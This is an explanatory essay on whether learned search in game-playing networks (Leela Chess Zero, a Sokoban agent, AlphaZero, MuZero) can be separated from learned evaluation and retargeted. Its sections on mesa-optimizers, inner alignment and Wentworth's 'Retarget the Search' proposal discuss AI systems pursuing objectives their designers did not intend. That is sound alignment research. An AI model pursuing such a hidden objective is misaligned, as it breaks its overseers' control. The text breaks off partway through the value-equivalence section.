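# Whether planning in game-playing neural networks can be separated from their learned evaluations

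## What search and evaluation are, and what separating them would mean

Some neural networks that learn to play games compute future moves internally before they output the next one. They learned to plan this way because training favoured good play, not because anyone programmed them to. Researchers have studied this planning most closely in the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and in the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM) agent, a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Any planning needs some standard of what counts as a good outcome, and these networks learned that standard in the same training, and in the same set of weights, as the planning. It is an open question whether the two can be separated, so that someone could keep the planning and change its goal.

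Sokoban illustrates the question. The player moves one square at a time up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls, four boxes and four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if nothing blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before anything looks wrong. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained their agent with these rewards: −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Solving a level in *n* steps without moving any box off a target therefore gives a total reward of 14 − 0.1*n*.

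If a trained agent plans well in this game, could the same planning push the boxes somewhere else, such as onto four unmarked squares along the left wall? To test this, we would leave the targets where they are and change something inside the network so that it plans competently for the squares along the wall. Redrawing the level with the targets on the left would not test this, because the agent would still have the same objective of pushing boxes onto marked squares. Some alignment researchers have proposed redirecting the planning of much more capable systems by changing them internally, which is why a box-pushing puzzle has attracted so much attention.

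### The four parts of a search algorithm

Search means computing candidate sequences of future actions and choosing among them. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that any algorithm for it requires:

1. a representation of states, such as where the player and the boxes are;
2. a transition model, which gives the states reachable from a given state by each action;
3. a heuristic, which determines which states to expand, that is, from which of the states found so far to look further;
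4. a value function, which determines which plan to choose once the search ends.

A\*, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, makes all four explicit. For example, a player might start on square 0 of a corridor of eleven squares, numbered −5 to 5, with the goal on square 3. The state is the player's square, and the transition model allows a step from *n* to *n* − 1 or *n* + 1. For each square it has reached, A\* adds the steps taken so far, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the steps still to go, *h*(*n*), and it always expands the square with the smallest sum *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*). With *h*(*n*) = |*n* − 3|, squares 0, 1, 2 and 3 all have *f* = 3, while square −1 has *f* = 1 + 4 = 5, so A\* goes straight to the goal and expands four squares, including the goal. If there are several complete plans, A\* chooses between them by their actual lengths.

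Chess needs a different kind of search because the opponent also moves. Alpha-beta search, the method used in the engine Stockfish, assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black has two replies, leading to positions that score 3 and 5 for White. Black will choose the 3, so White's move is worth 3. After White's second move, the first reply the program examines scores 2. The program can stop there, because Black can hold White to 2 or less and White's first move guarantees 3. Trying White's moves in the opposite order would have required a fourth evaluation and given the same answer. Here the state is the board position, and the transition model is the rules of chess. The heuristic is the order in which the program tries moves, together with its criteria for abandoning lines. The value function scores the position at the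 end of each line, and in recent versions of Stockfish it is machine-learned.

This list includes two standards of good and bad. The heuristic rates states during the search, and the value function rates plans after it ends. "Evaluation" covers both, along with any other learned signal that marks states, moves or plans as better or worse.

Suppose the goal in the corridor moves to square −3 and the check that recognises the goal is corrected, but the old *h* stays in place. Squares 0 to 3 still have *f* = 3, so A\* first searches in the wrong direction. It then expands squares 4 and −1 (*f* = 5), squares 5 and −2 (*f* = 7), and finally square −3 (*f* = 9), making nine expansions where four would do. A program with unlimited time still reaches the goal, but one limited to six expansions fails, even though its state representation, transition model and final check are all correct. Neural networks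 have similar limits. Leela's network has 15 layers to compute a move, and the DRC agent has nine layers' worth of sequential computation per step, though it carries its internal state over to the next step and can continue from there.

### Look-ahead without search

A network can take future moves into account without searching through them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes an illustrative puzzle in which White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn can capture it. Black's only reply is to capture the knight, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Chess players call such a sequence the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides from a given position. Each side's turn counts as one move here, so the knight makes the 1st move, the pawn the 2nd and the rook the 3rd.

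Someone who only counts pieces sees White throw away a knight. Finding the move for the right reason requires some representation of the rook on h4 two moves later. Representing specific future moves and using them to choose the present one is called look-ahead. It is weaker than search because it requires only a single line. Search would also involve exploring alternatives, such as a quiet rook move and a queen check, and comparing where the three lines lead. Jenner and colleagues draw the same distinction and claim only look-ahead; they did not test whether the network compares lines.

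Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, partly tested this. He collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, between which the network split its probability about evenly, and then disrupted its activations on squares belonging to one line at a time. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move of the other. This would be expected if the two lines compete, and is hard to explain if the network only ever represents one. Cruz concedes that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

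A system may also choose without looking ahead at all. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. It may have compared both paths, used a stored response to a familiar sight, or followed a local rule, and its behavior would look the same from outside in each case. Sion therefore wants separate evidence that a system contains information about a possible future, that it actively computes that future, and that the result guides its choice.

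Some definitions of planning include evaluation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. If this definition is right, the sensible question is whether a different evaluation could replace the original one, since an agent with no evaluation would not be planning.

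The chess puzzle has a similar complication, because "best line" presupposes a standard. In losing chess, a variant where the aim is to get rid of one's own pieces, the same position would have a different principal variation. So if a network represents the knight sacrifice and the rook move, two different designs could be responsible. The network might have a general-purpose generator of lines and a standard that picks out the winning one, or it might have a single mechanism that only produces lines that are good in ordinary chess. Evidence of look-ahead fits both designs, but only the general-purpose generator would be much use for a new objective.

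### Three meanings of "separate"

Saying that search and evaluation are separate inside a network can mean at least three things. They may be *located apart*, in different components. They may be *readable apart*, so that an observer can extract the plan and the score independently. Or they may be *separable*, which is the sense that matters here: someone can replace the evaluation, and the search still works competently with the new one. Search and evaluation are *entangled*, the opposite of separable, when they share activations or weights in such a way that changing the evaluation damages or alters the search.

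The outputs of a chess network show how two parts can be in different places without being separable. A policy network maps a position to a probability for each legal move. A value head is an output that predicts the final result of the game (or, in a game like Sokoban, the total future reward). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the Leela network as having a policy head and a value head that read from the same layers. The policy head learns to match how often Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores lines of play, visited each move during the training games, while the value head learns to predict how those games ended.

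Separating search from evaluation would take more than separating the value head from the rest of the network. The policy and value heads share a body, but neither feeds into the other, so when the policy network chooses a move on its own, deleting or replacing the value head would not change the move. Any evaluation that shapes the look-ahead must be in the shared body or the policy head. The two heads can also conflict. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output favours another. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the winning move than to the position after the move the network plays.

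A plan and an evaluation may be inseparable even if an observer can read each of them from the network. A hypothetical network might store one number for each square of a Sokoban level. A positive number would mean that a box will move right from that square, and the number's size would reflect how strongly this route beats its rivals. An observer could read the route from the sign and the score from the size with perfect accuracy, but could not replace the score independently of the route, because both are the same number. Lowering the score far enough would erase the route. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that some of the DRC agent's activations similarly record both the intended path and something like a value attached to it.

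Evaluation can be separable from search even if it is not confined to one part of the system. Suppose the corridor program computes its estimates in fifty scattered lines of code that all refer to one stored number, the position of the goal. Changing that number from 3 to −3 corrects every estimate at once, and the search runs as well as before. A network could in principle work the same way, with evaluation spread through all its layers but dependent on a single signal that an experimenter can find and alter. A map of which component does what is therefore helpful, but it doesn't settle whether search and evaluation are separable.

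Measuring an agent's competence after the swap would settle whether its search and evaluation are separable. Suppose the agent solves nine in ten levels with the marked targets. If, after the intervention, it delivers the boxes to the left wall in about nine of ten comparable levels, its search and evaluation are separable, at least for that objective. If it succeeds in only one in ten, or only where the route is obvious, they are entangled. Results in between are quite possible. An agent might do well with a similar objective (three targets rather than four) and badly with a very different one (keeping all boxes off the targets), so any claim of separability should state the range of objectives tested.

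### What the standard methods can establish

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations *g* by a learned vector *w* for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest product. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, provided that the probe isn't computing the answer itself. Jenner and colleagues checked for this using a copy of Leela's network with random weights. Their probe predicted the target square of the third move with 92% accuracy in the trained network and 15% in the random one.

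However, a network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with its target. Sion encountered this problem when he tried to decode the path that a language model had not chosen, because a decoder could identify the chosen path and infer the other by elimination. When he used matched pairs of tasks that held the relevant cues fixed, accuracy was 0.521, against 0.5 for guessing. He adds that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since another method might have found it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which then need causal tests. One successful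 probe for plans and another for scores would therefore show only that the two can be read separately.

Activation patching is such a causal test. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, for instance the knight puzzle and a slightly altered board where the sacrifice no longer works. She then reruns the original board, replacing one activation, say the one on h4 in a middle layer, with the corresponding activation from the altered board. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the choice depended on something stored in that activation. Researchers usually report the change in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)); a drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%.

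The activation on h4 might encode "the rook goes here", "this line is winning", or both, and patching replaces everything it encodes. Patching can therefore test separation only if the two inputs differ in a single respect, having either the same route with different values or different routes of equal value. Such pairs are hard to construct because in most games a route's value depends on where it leads. Patching one place at a time can also miss effects spread over many components. Cruz found with probes that Leela's network encodes the opponent's moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that those moves matter.

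Ablation removes a component, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. If removing component A left the agent forming sensible routes but choosing badly among them, and removing component B spoiled the routes but left the ranking intact, that would be decent evidence that different components handle planning and evaluation. It would not show that another evaluation could replace A, because the rest of the network may rely on details of A's output that no substitute reproduces. Crude ablations provide even less evidence. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC agent's hidden state with its average at the start of each step, the agent solved no levels, but this result does not help distinguish planning from evaluation because everything passes through the hidden state.

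Steering changes behaviour by adding to or scaling activations or weights, and it comes closest to a direct test. Bush and colleagues took the vector *w* that their probe had learned for a concept such as "a box will leave this square to the right" and added it to the DRC agent's activations at a chosen square. In levels with a short route and a long one, this could make the agent take the long one, which is good evidence that the agent acts on its internal plan. But they counted a success only when the agent still solved the level, with every box on a target, so the steering changed the agent's route without changing its objective.

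To demonstrate separability, steering would have to change the evaluation and leave the network to find the routes, in levels the experimenter has not solved beforehand. If the experimenter has to mark the path square by square, the experimenter has done the search. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether any steering intervention has the predicted effect, whether it is specific, and what side effects it has. For the Sokoban agent, this means checking whether the boxes reach the left wall, whether the agent has stopped aiming for the marked targets, and whether it still avoids pushing boxes into corners where they get stuck.

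## Why training might keep search and evaluation apart or fuse them

Nobody designed the planning in these networks, so whether its objective can be replaced depends on what training happened to favour. Alignment researchers were arguing about this before anyone had reverse-engineered such a network. Some expect training to produce a general search routine that accepts its goal as an input. Others expect the goal to be spread throughout the search, affecting even which moves it considers.

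### Learned optimizers and the proposal to retarget them

Much of the debate goes back to Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization* when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function it represents explicitly. A trained network that fits this definition is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and researchers have since applied the label to the Sokoban agent.

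An explicit objective may still be hard to replace. A network could compute a clear score for each plan while thousands of its other weights are tuned to the same objective, and changing the score would not change those weights. The definition also relies on the word "search", which may be less clear than it looks. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that we have good examples of search algorithms but don't really understand the general class, which seems much larger than the examples suggest.

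In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) turned the idea of a learned optimizer into a proposal called "Just Retarget the Search". The experimenter finds the network's search process and its internal concept of whatever we want it to pursue, then rewires the search, or sets its input, so that it aims at that concept. In Sokoban, this would mean finding how the agent represents the squares along the left wall and making its planner treat them as the destination.

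If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, where a trained system pursues a different objective from the one its designers intended. Someone would still have to choose a good objective, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. He also assumes that the network has a suitable concept to aim the search at and, more importantly here, that it contains a general-purpose, retargetable search.

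### The case for a replaceable goal

Wentworth defended the second assumption in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Because the goal is an input, any such process is retargetable. The open question is why training would produce one.

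His main argument is that it would be simpler than the alternatives. Suppose an agent has to get from any square to any other in a maze of 50 squares. It could memorise the first step for each pair of squares, which takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 entries, and ten such mazes would take 24,500. A search routine needs only a map of each maze and a method that stays the same for every maze and destination. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training processes generally favour less complex solutions, and that encoding how to search for good behaviour can take much less space than encoding the behaviour itself. Wentworth adds a reason why training would find the compact solution. A solution that uses fewer of the network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it.

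However, the maze example only supports a replaceable goal if the goal varies. Suppose the exit is always on the same square. One maze then needs only 49 entries, which a network could easily memorise. If the walls change every time, the network has to search instead, but it can search with the exit's position built in. It gains from keeping the goal separate from the search only if the goal varies too. Thane Ruthenis argued in the comments that agents often face situations they could not have memorised answers to, which puts direct pressure on them to be general. Wentworth accepted that his post had missed this point. But that pressure could produce an agent that handles unfamiliar situations well and pursues the same goal in all of them.

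Wentworth's better argument for networks with a fixed goal is that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, we might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and this smaller problem has its own destination. One routine that accepts any destination can solve both. Similarly, in Sokoban, to push a box to the right, the player must first walk to the square on the box's left, and that square is different for each box. So even an agent that only puts boxes on targets needs to plan walks to many different squares, and one box-routing mechanism could serve all four boxes.

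Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the same post, accepted part of this but rejected the argument from simplicity. He thinks networks generalise because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds solutions where the sum of the squared weights is small, which needn't be the solutions with the shortest description. For example, a network that has 100 identical copies of a signal and must pass it on at full strength can use one connection with a weight of 1, or 100 connections with weights of 0.01. The squared weights sum to 1 with one connection and 0.01 with 100, so weight decay favours using all 100.

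Vendrov also argued that if training favoured compact solutions, we should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops dramatically after about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that, based on some of his own mathematics, small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent, and that a factor of two is already a lot. Their exchange ended without agreement, so simplicity seems a weak basis for predicting how a particular network is organised.

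Vendrov accepted the argument from recursion, but only for recurrent networks. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can run one routine on the main problem and then again on a smaller one. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a transformer would need another copy of the routine for every nested use. The DRC agent that plays Sokoban is recurrent and Leela's chess network is a transformer, so the argument gives us more reason to expect a replaceable goal in the DRC agent than in Leela.

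### Why efficient search might absorb its evaluation

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, commented on Wentworth's original post that the systems we care about probably won't contain a retargetable search. He gave the idea a low prior because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and the arguments for it seemed relatively weak to him. He also thought that training selects strongly for computational efficiency. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with those plans.

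A serious problem for retargeting is that the old objective may also determine which plans the agent generates. Suppose the Sokoban agent generates ten candidate plans and picks the one with the highest score. If all ten take the boxes to the marked targets, then under a new score that rewards boxes on the left wall, the agent can only pick whichever plan leaves them closest to that wall. It still can't do the new task, even if the experimenter replaced the final evaluation perfectly.

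In chess, using evaluation early can greatly shorten a search. If each side has 35 legal moves in every position, looking four moves ahead means scoring 35^4 = 1,500,625 final positions. Alpha-beta search that always tries the best move first needs to score only 2 × 35^2 − 1 = 2,449, about 600 times fewer. To get close to that number, a program needs good guesses about which moves are best before it searches them. A program that guesses well for ordinary chess would guess badly for a player who wants to lose pieces, and would have to score many more positions.

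In some problems, a player can't judge a position before the end. In a discussion of the argument by Hubinger and colleagues, one commenter invented a game in which two players take turns adding A or B to a string. A hash function scrambles the string after each turn, and the first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. No intermediate string looks better than another, so the obvious method is to work through the 2^10 = 1,024 possible games and check how each one ends. Retargeting this search to make the first bit 0 would be easy, because only the final check refers to the goal. Chess and Sokoban, by contrast, have many patterns that a network can use to judge a position early, and we should expect evaluation to spread into the search under those conditions.

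Another commenter on Wentworth's proposal made a similar point about Stockfish. Stockfish's search is retargetable, but its speed comes from heuristics that only help with winning. Retargeting it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, the commenter suggested, would make those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames useless. (Keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40 would be a better example, since each side starts with eight and can't gain any.) The commenter expects such heuristics to multiply a search's speed, which would leave general algorithms unable to compete. Someone else replied that a retargeted system might be inefficient but still good enough. That may be true for a system that can run for longer, but a network with a fixed number of layers has less room to compensate.

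Wentworth answers that good heuristics depend mostly on the environment and very little on the goal. In his example of a maze, the shortest route if we ignore the walls is a straight line, and its length helps decide which squares to explore first. This method, which he calls problem relaxation, drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution to guide the search on the full one. It works for any destination, so a network that had learned it could produce new heuristics for a new goal. Vendrov said this was a strong reason to expect learned search that looks something like A\*.

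Sokoban suggests that Wentworth is only partly right. A box that touches a wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it. This fact about the environment is useful for any goal. In most levels, the agent needs to conclude from it that it shouldn't push a box against a wall that has no target along it. But that conclusion depends on the goal, and it is wrong if the goal is to line the boxes up along the left wall. An agent that had learned the fact could work out what to do, whereas one that had learned only the conclusion would avoid the pushes it now needs to make.

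Storing the conclusion is a form of caching, which means keeping the result of a computation to avoid repeating it. Wentworth expects caching to help with many goals, since the same smaller problems keep recurring. That is plausible for routes, because a stored path around an obstacle is useful whatever the player does on the other side. It's much less plausible for judgements like "this box is lost". The DRC agent can do only a limited amount of computation per step, so recognising a lost box immediately would save it a lot of work. With a single fixed reward, nothing in training would penalise it for storing the judgement without the reasons.

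### Where Shah and Wentworth ended up

Shah and Wentworth eventually found that they had been imagining different systems. Shah was thinking of a network that is itself a search with one built-in objective. He asked why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that objective, since it would never have another. Wentworth was thinking of a network that contains a search routine and calls it repeatedly with new subproblems. He would change only the outermost call, which sets the overall goal, and let the routine keep generating its own subgoals.

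They also disagreed about whether we could easily retarget an adult human's search if we could read and edit the brain. Shah doubted it. Wentworth thought we could, since people already take on arbitrary tasks and work out how to do them. He gave the example of Benito, who works on LessWrong and whose job had included building a prototype office, shipping books internationally and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. But he conceded that most people mostly act on cached answers, and that someone whose search had a single fixed target would be very unlike a normal human.

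Shah eventually accepted that a network could have the structure Wentworth described, and he saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. He still expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training and to rely less on search. For the two game-playing networks, the disagreement is therefore about whether they contain a routine that they reuse for different subgoals, and how much of their competence comes from it.

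### What to expect in Sokoban and chess

Look-ahead fits both views, so the test is what happens to the plans when the objective changes. The result may still be hard to interpret if there are several equally good ways to divide the same activations into search and evaluation.

In Sokoban, the layout of walls, boxes and targets changes from level to level, but the goal is always to push the boxes onto the targets. The agent therefore has to read the targets' positions from each new level and plan around them. This gives us good reason to expect an internal signal for "target here" that an experimenter could rewrite. If she edited that signal to mark four squares along the left wall and erased the original marks, the agent might well plan competently for the new squares. Its behaviour would be the same whether we described the change as a new objective or as a false belief about where the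 targets are.

Rewriting the signal would work only for objectives like "put the boxes on these squares". Training never rewarded the agent for keeping boxes off targets, or for leaving them where they are and walking to a corner, so nothing in training favored a signal that could express these goals. The agent might still be able to walk to a corner if it has a general routine for planning walks, as the recursion argument suggests. Keeping boxes off targets while still moving them would require a different standard for judging pushes, and the case for separation gives little reason to think the agent could do this.

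If Wentworth is right about Sokoban, the same components should plan a box's route to any reachable square, marked or not. The agent should solve nearly as many levels after the change as before, and its remaining failures should resemble those it made before. If the evaluation is part of the search, the agent should rarely generate candidate routes to unmarked squares, and the activations that encode a route should also encode how good it is. Its failures after the change should cluster where the old and new objectives conflict. For example, it might push a box almost to the left wall and stop before the last push.

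Chess offers less reason to expect separation. The aim is always checkmate and isn't specified in the input, so the network doesn't need an internal signal for the goal. It faces varied subgoals, such as winning a queen or trapping a king, but Leela's network can't easily reuse one routine for all of them in a single pass through its layers. If it nevertheless has a general generator of lines, it should represent sensible continuations even after moves that are terrible in ordinary chess, such as giving away the queen. In that case, a fairly compact change should also make it look ahead competently for another aim. Keeping pawns until move 40 would be a cleaner test than losing chess, because losing chess also makes captures compulsory, which changes the transition model as well as the objective. If search and evaluation are entangled, the network should work out continuations mainly for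 moves that are promising in ordinary chess, leaving very few lines to choose from under a new objective.

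## Separation in engines with hand-written search

In game engines with hand-written search, the search is ordinary code that calls an evaluation function, and anyone with the source can replace that function. In Leela's policy network and the DRC agent, researchers have to find the planning before they can ask whether its goal is replaceable. If search and evaluation are separable anywhere, they should be separable in the hand-written engines, so these engines are a useful standard of comparison for the networks.

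Even so, Stockfish's search contains heuristics that suit only the goal of winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how they worked in the 2016 version. Futility pruning, for example, assumes a limit on how far the evaluation can change. Suppose White already has a line worth +3, and the program reaches a position worth −1 with a quiet move left to examine. If quiet moves change the score by at most 2, this one can't reach +3, so the program can safely skip it. Under a new objective that gives 10 points for walking the king to the far side of the board, the program would skip moves that it ought to examine. Stockfish also assumes in most positions that passing would be worse than the best legal move, but a player who only wants to keep pawns might prefer to pass. An engineer can at least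 read and rewrite these assumptions. AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built, replaced such hand-written chess knowledge with a neural network.

### How Monte Carlo tree search uses a network

AlphaZero's network has a policy head and a value head, as Leela's does, and its value estimates run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search around it is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions by repeating four steps:

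1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches one that it has not yet evaluated.
2. **Expand.** It adds this position to the tree and uses the rules of the game to list the legal moves.
3. **Evaluate.** The network runs once on the new position. Its policy head gives each legal move a probability, called the prior, and its value head estimates the result.
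4. **Back up.** The program passes the estimate back along the path and averages it into the value of every move on the way, flipping the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If a move has an average of 0.2 after three visits and the fourth returns −0.6, its average falls to 0.

The score in the first step is *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*), where:

- *Q* is the average value of the move so far;
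- *P* is its prior;
- *n* is the number of times the search has visited the move;
- *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in the same position;
- *c* sets how much weight the second term gets against *Q*.

The second term is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them. When the search ends (after 800 repetitions per move in AlphaZero's training), AlphaZero uses the visit counts to choose its move. In competitive play, it picks the move with the most visits.

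Ordinary code represents the positions, applies the rules and scores finished games. The learned judgements enter the search through *P* and through the values that make up *Q*. AlphaZero relies heavily on these judgements. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues credit the network with focusing the search on the most promising lines.

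### What the old prior does to a new objective

Suppose we replace the value head with one for a new objective and leave the policy head alone. A position has two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.95 and B with a prior of 0.05. *Q* starts at 0 for both, and the first visit goes to A. While B has no visits and A's average stays at 0, A scores *c* · 0.95 · √*N* / (1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of visits to A, and B scores *c* · 0.05 · √*N*. The two scores are equal when 0.95 / (1 + *n*) = 0.05, which happens after 18 visits to A. Until then the program has never evaluated B, so the new value head can't affect the search through its rating of B, however high that rating would be.

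The new value head can make the search try B sooner by giving A a low value. With *c* = 1.25 and an average of −0.5 for A, the search tries B after only two visits. Once the search has tried B, the value head can also draw more visits to it by giving it a high value. If A stays at 0 and every visit to B returns 0.8, B receives every visit from the 19th onwards and has more visits than A from the 37th. A search with a budget of 800 visits would therefore play B, but one with a budget of 30 would still play A.

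The delay gets much worse if the new objective needs several unlikely moves in a row. If each move has a prior of 0.05 and all positions get the same value until the plan is complete, the search first completes a one-move plan after about 20 visits, a two-move plan after about 400, and a three-move plan after about 8,000. It would get there much sooner if the value head gave higher scores to positions partway through the plan. The new evaluation therefore has to measure progress in unfinished plans as well as success in finished ones.

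Sandmann and colleagues tested how much a bad prior weakens the engine's play. They gave the full engine, including search, 8,648 of the puzzles whose winning move Leela's policy network favours in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They then repeated the test with priors read from the network's second-to-last layer, keeping the value head the same. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the winning move.

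| Search budget (positions) | Usual prior | Prior from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

(The zero is there by construction, since with a budget of one the engine plays the policy network's top move, and these are puzzles where that move is wrong.)

The search works with either prior, and a misleading one mostly just slows it down. But this was a fairly easy test, because the value head still had the right objective and the usual policy gave the winning move a median probability of 0.159, high enough for the search to try it early. A new objective might require moves that look absurd in ordinary chess. Under the same assumptions as before, a move with a prior of 0.001, next to one with 0.999, would be tried only after 998 visits, which is more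 than AlphaZero's whole search budget for a move in training.

An experimenter could flatten the prior instead of replacing it. Leela's engine already does this mildly by default, with a setting that would cut the wait in the first example from 18 visits to about 8. In self-play training, Leela also treats unvisited moves as certain wins, but only at the root, so it tries every root move at least once. Making the prior completely uniform would remove the old preferences, but it would also remove the guidance. With 35 legal moves per position, there are 1,225 two-move sequences, so a budget of 800 visits wouldn't cover even those. Searching for the new objective as efficiently as before therefore requires a new prior.

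### Why the policy learns search and evaluation together

A new prior has to come from training. AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing every move by tree search, and then adjusts the network to minimise

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + a penalty on large weights.

Here *v* is the value head's estimate for a position and *z* is the game's result. π is each move's share of the search's visits, *p* is the policy head's probability for that move, and the sum runs over the moves. If the search visited move A 600 times and move B 200 times, the policy head learns to give them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

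The visit shares depend on which positions the search explored and on how the value head rated them. The policy head is trained on one number per move that combines both influences, so its target doesn't distinguish a move that leads nowhere interesting from one that leads somewhere interesting but bad for the player. Leela's policy network learned from targets of this kind, so any look-ahead it contains developed because it helped predict the combined result of search and evaluation, and the loss never rewarded keeping the two separate.

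The value head is tied to the old objective in a less obvious way. It predicts the results of games in which both sides are trying to win. If the new goal were to keep pawns until move 40, a good value head would have to predict how many pawns survive when the engine plays to protect them, and it would need examples of such play to learn this. A hand-written function that counts pawns would not be enough, because it would rate a position highly just before the opponent captures three of them. In practice, retargeting AlphaZero would therefore mean changing a few lines of code that score finished games and running the training loop again.

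### Giving the engine a new game

Silver and colleagues did something similar on a large scale when they applied the same program to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They kept the search algorithm, the network architecture and every setting except the amount of random noise that encourages exploration. They had to supply new rules and new encodings of the board and moves for each game. Their encoding of chess, for example, has 4,672 possible moves, while their encoding of shogi has 11,259.

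AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, trained from random weights for 700,000 steps. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 specialised processors generating 21 to 44 million games in each case. The method of producing a player generalises across games, but *Learning to Play* (2026), which discusses AlphaZero as a step towards general game playing, notes that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well.

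The same search code played three games at a superhuman level, which is good evidence that it is separable from what the network has learned. The result shows little about the minimum retraining a new objective needs, because Go differs from chess in its board, pieces and rules as well as in its aim. If a chess engine's objective were changed to keeping its pawns, the board and legal moves would stay the same, and much of what its network had learned about attacks and defences might still be useful. Silver and colleagues trained from scratch for each game, so they couldn't have measured how much retraining such a change would need.

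### When the engine learns the rules as well

AlphaZero's transition model is code, so a new objective can't damage it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which has to learn its transition model. MuZero keeps a similar tree search but replaces the simulated positions with three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position.

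To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues took sequences of actions from earlier games and ran the transition function forward five steps. At each step they compared the predicted reward with the reward the game gave, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted policy with the share of search visits each action received. They never compared the hidden state with the real board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition function has no training target of its own. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

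MuZero learns its transitions only through their effect on rewards, values and policies, so its training does not require it to represent a difference that affects none of them. This matters for separability because a transition model seems like the one part of a planner that should not depend on goals, since a box pushed right moves right whatever we want the box for.

For example, suppose a MuZero agent learns Sokoban with a single reward for finishing a level. Once a box is stuck in a corner with no target, no future action earns a reward. The agent's model could represent every lost position by the same hidden state and still predict reward and value perfectly. Now suppose we want the boxes along the left wall. A box stuck in the top-left corner is where we want it, while one stuck in the bottom-right corner can never get there, but such a model gives both positions the same hidden state.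 Replacing the value function wouldn't help, because the hidden state lacks the information a new one needs.

### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea exact. A model predicts rewards and transitions. Given a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the model's update for each state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected *v* of the next state, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and every function in those sets.

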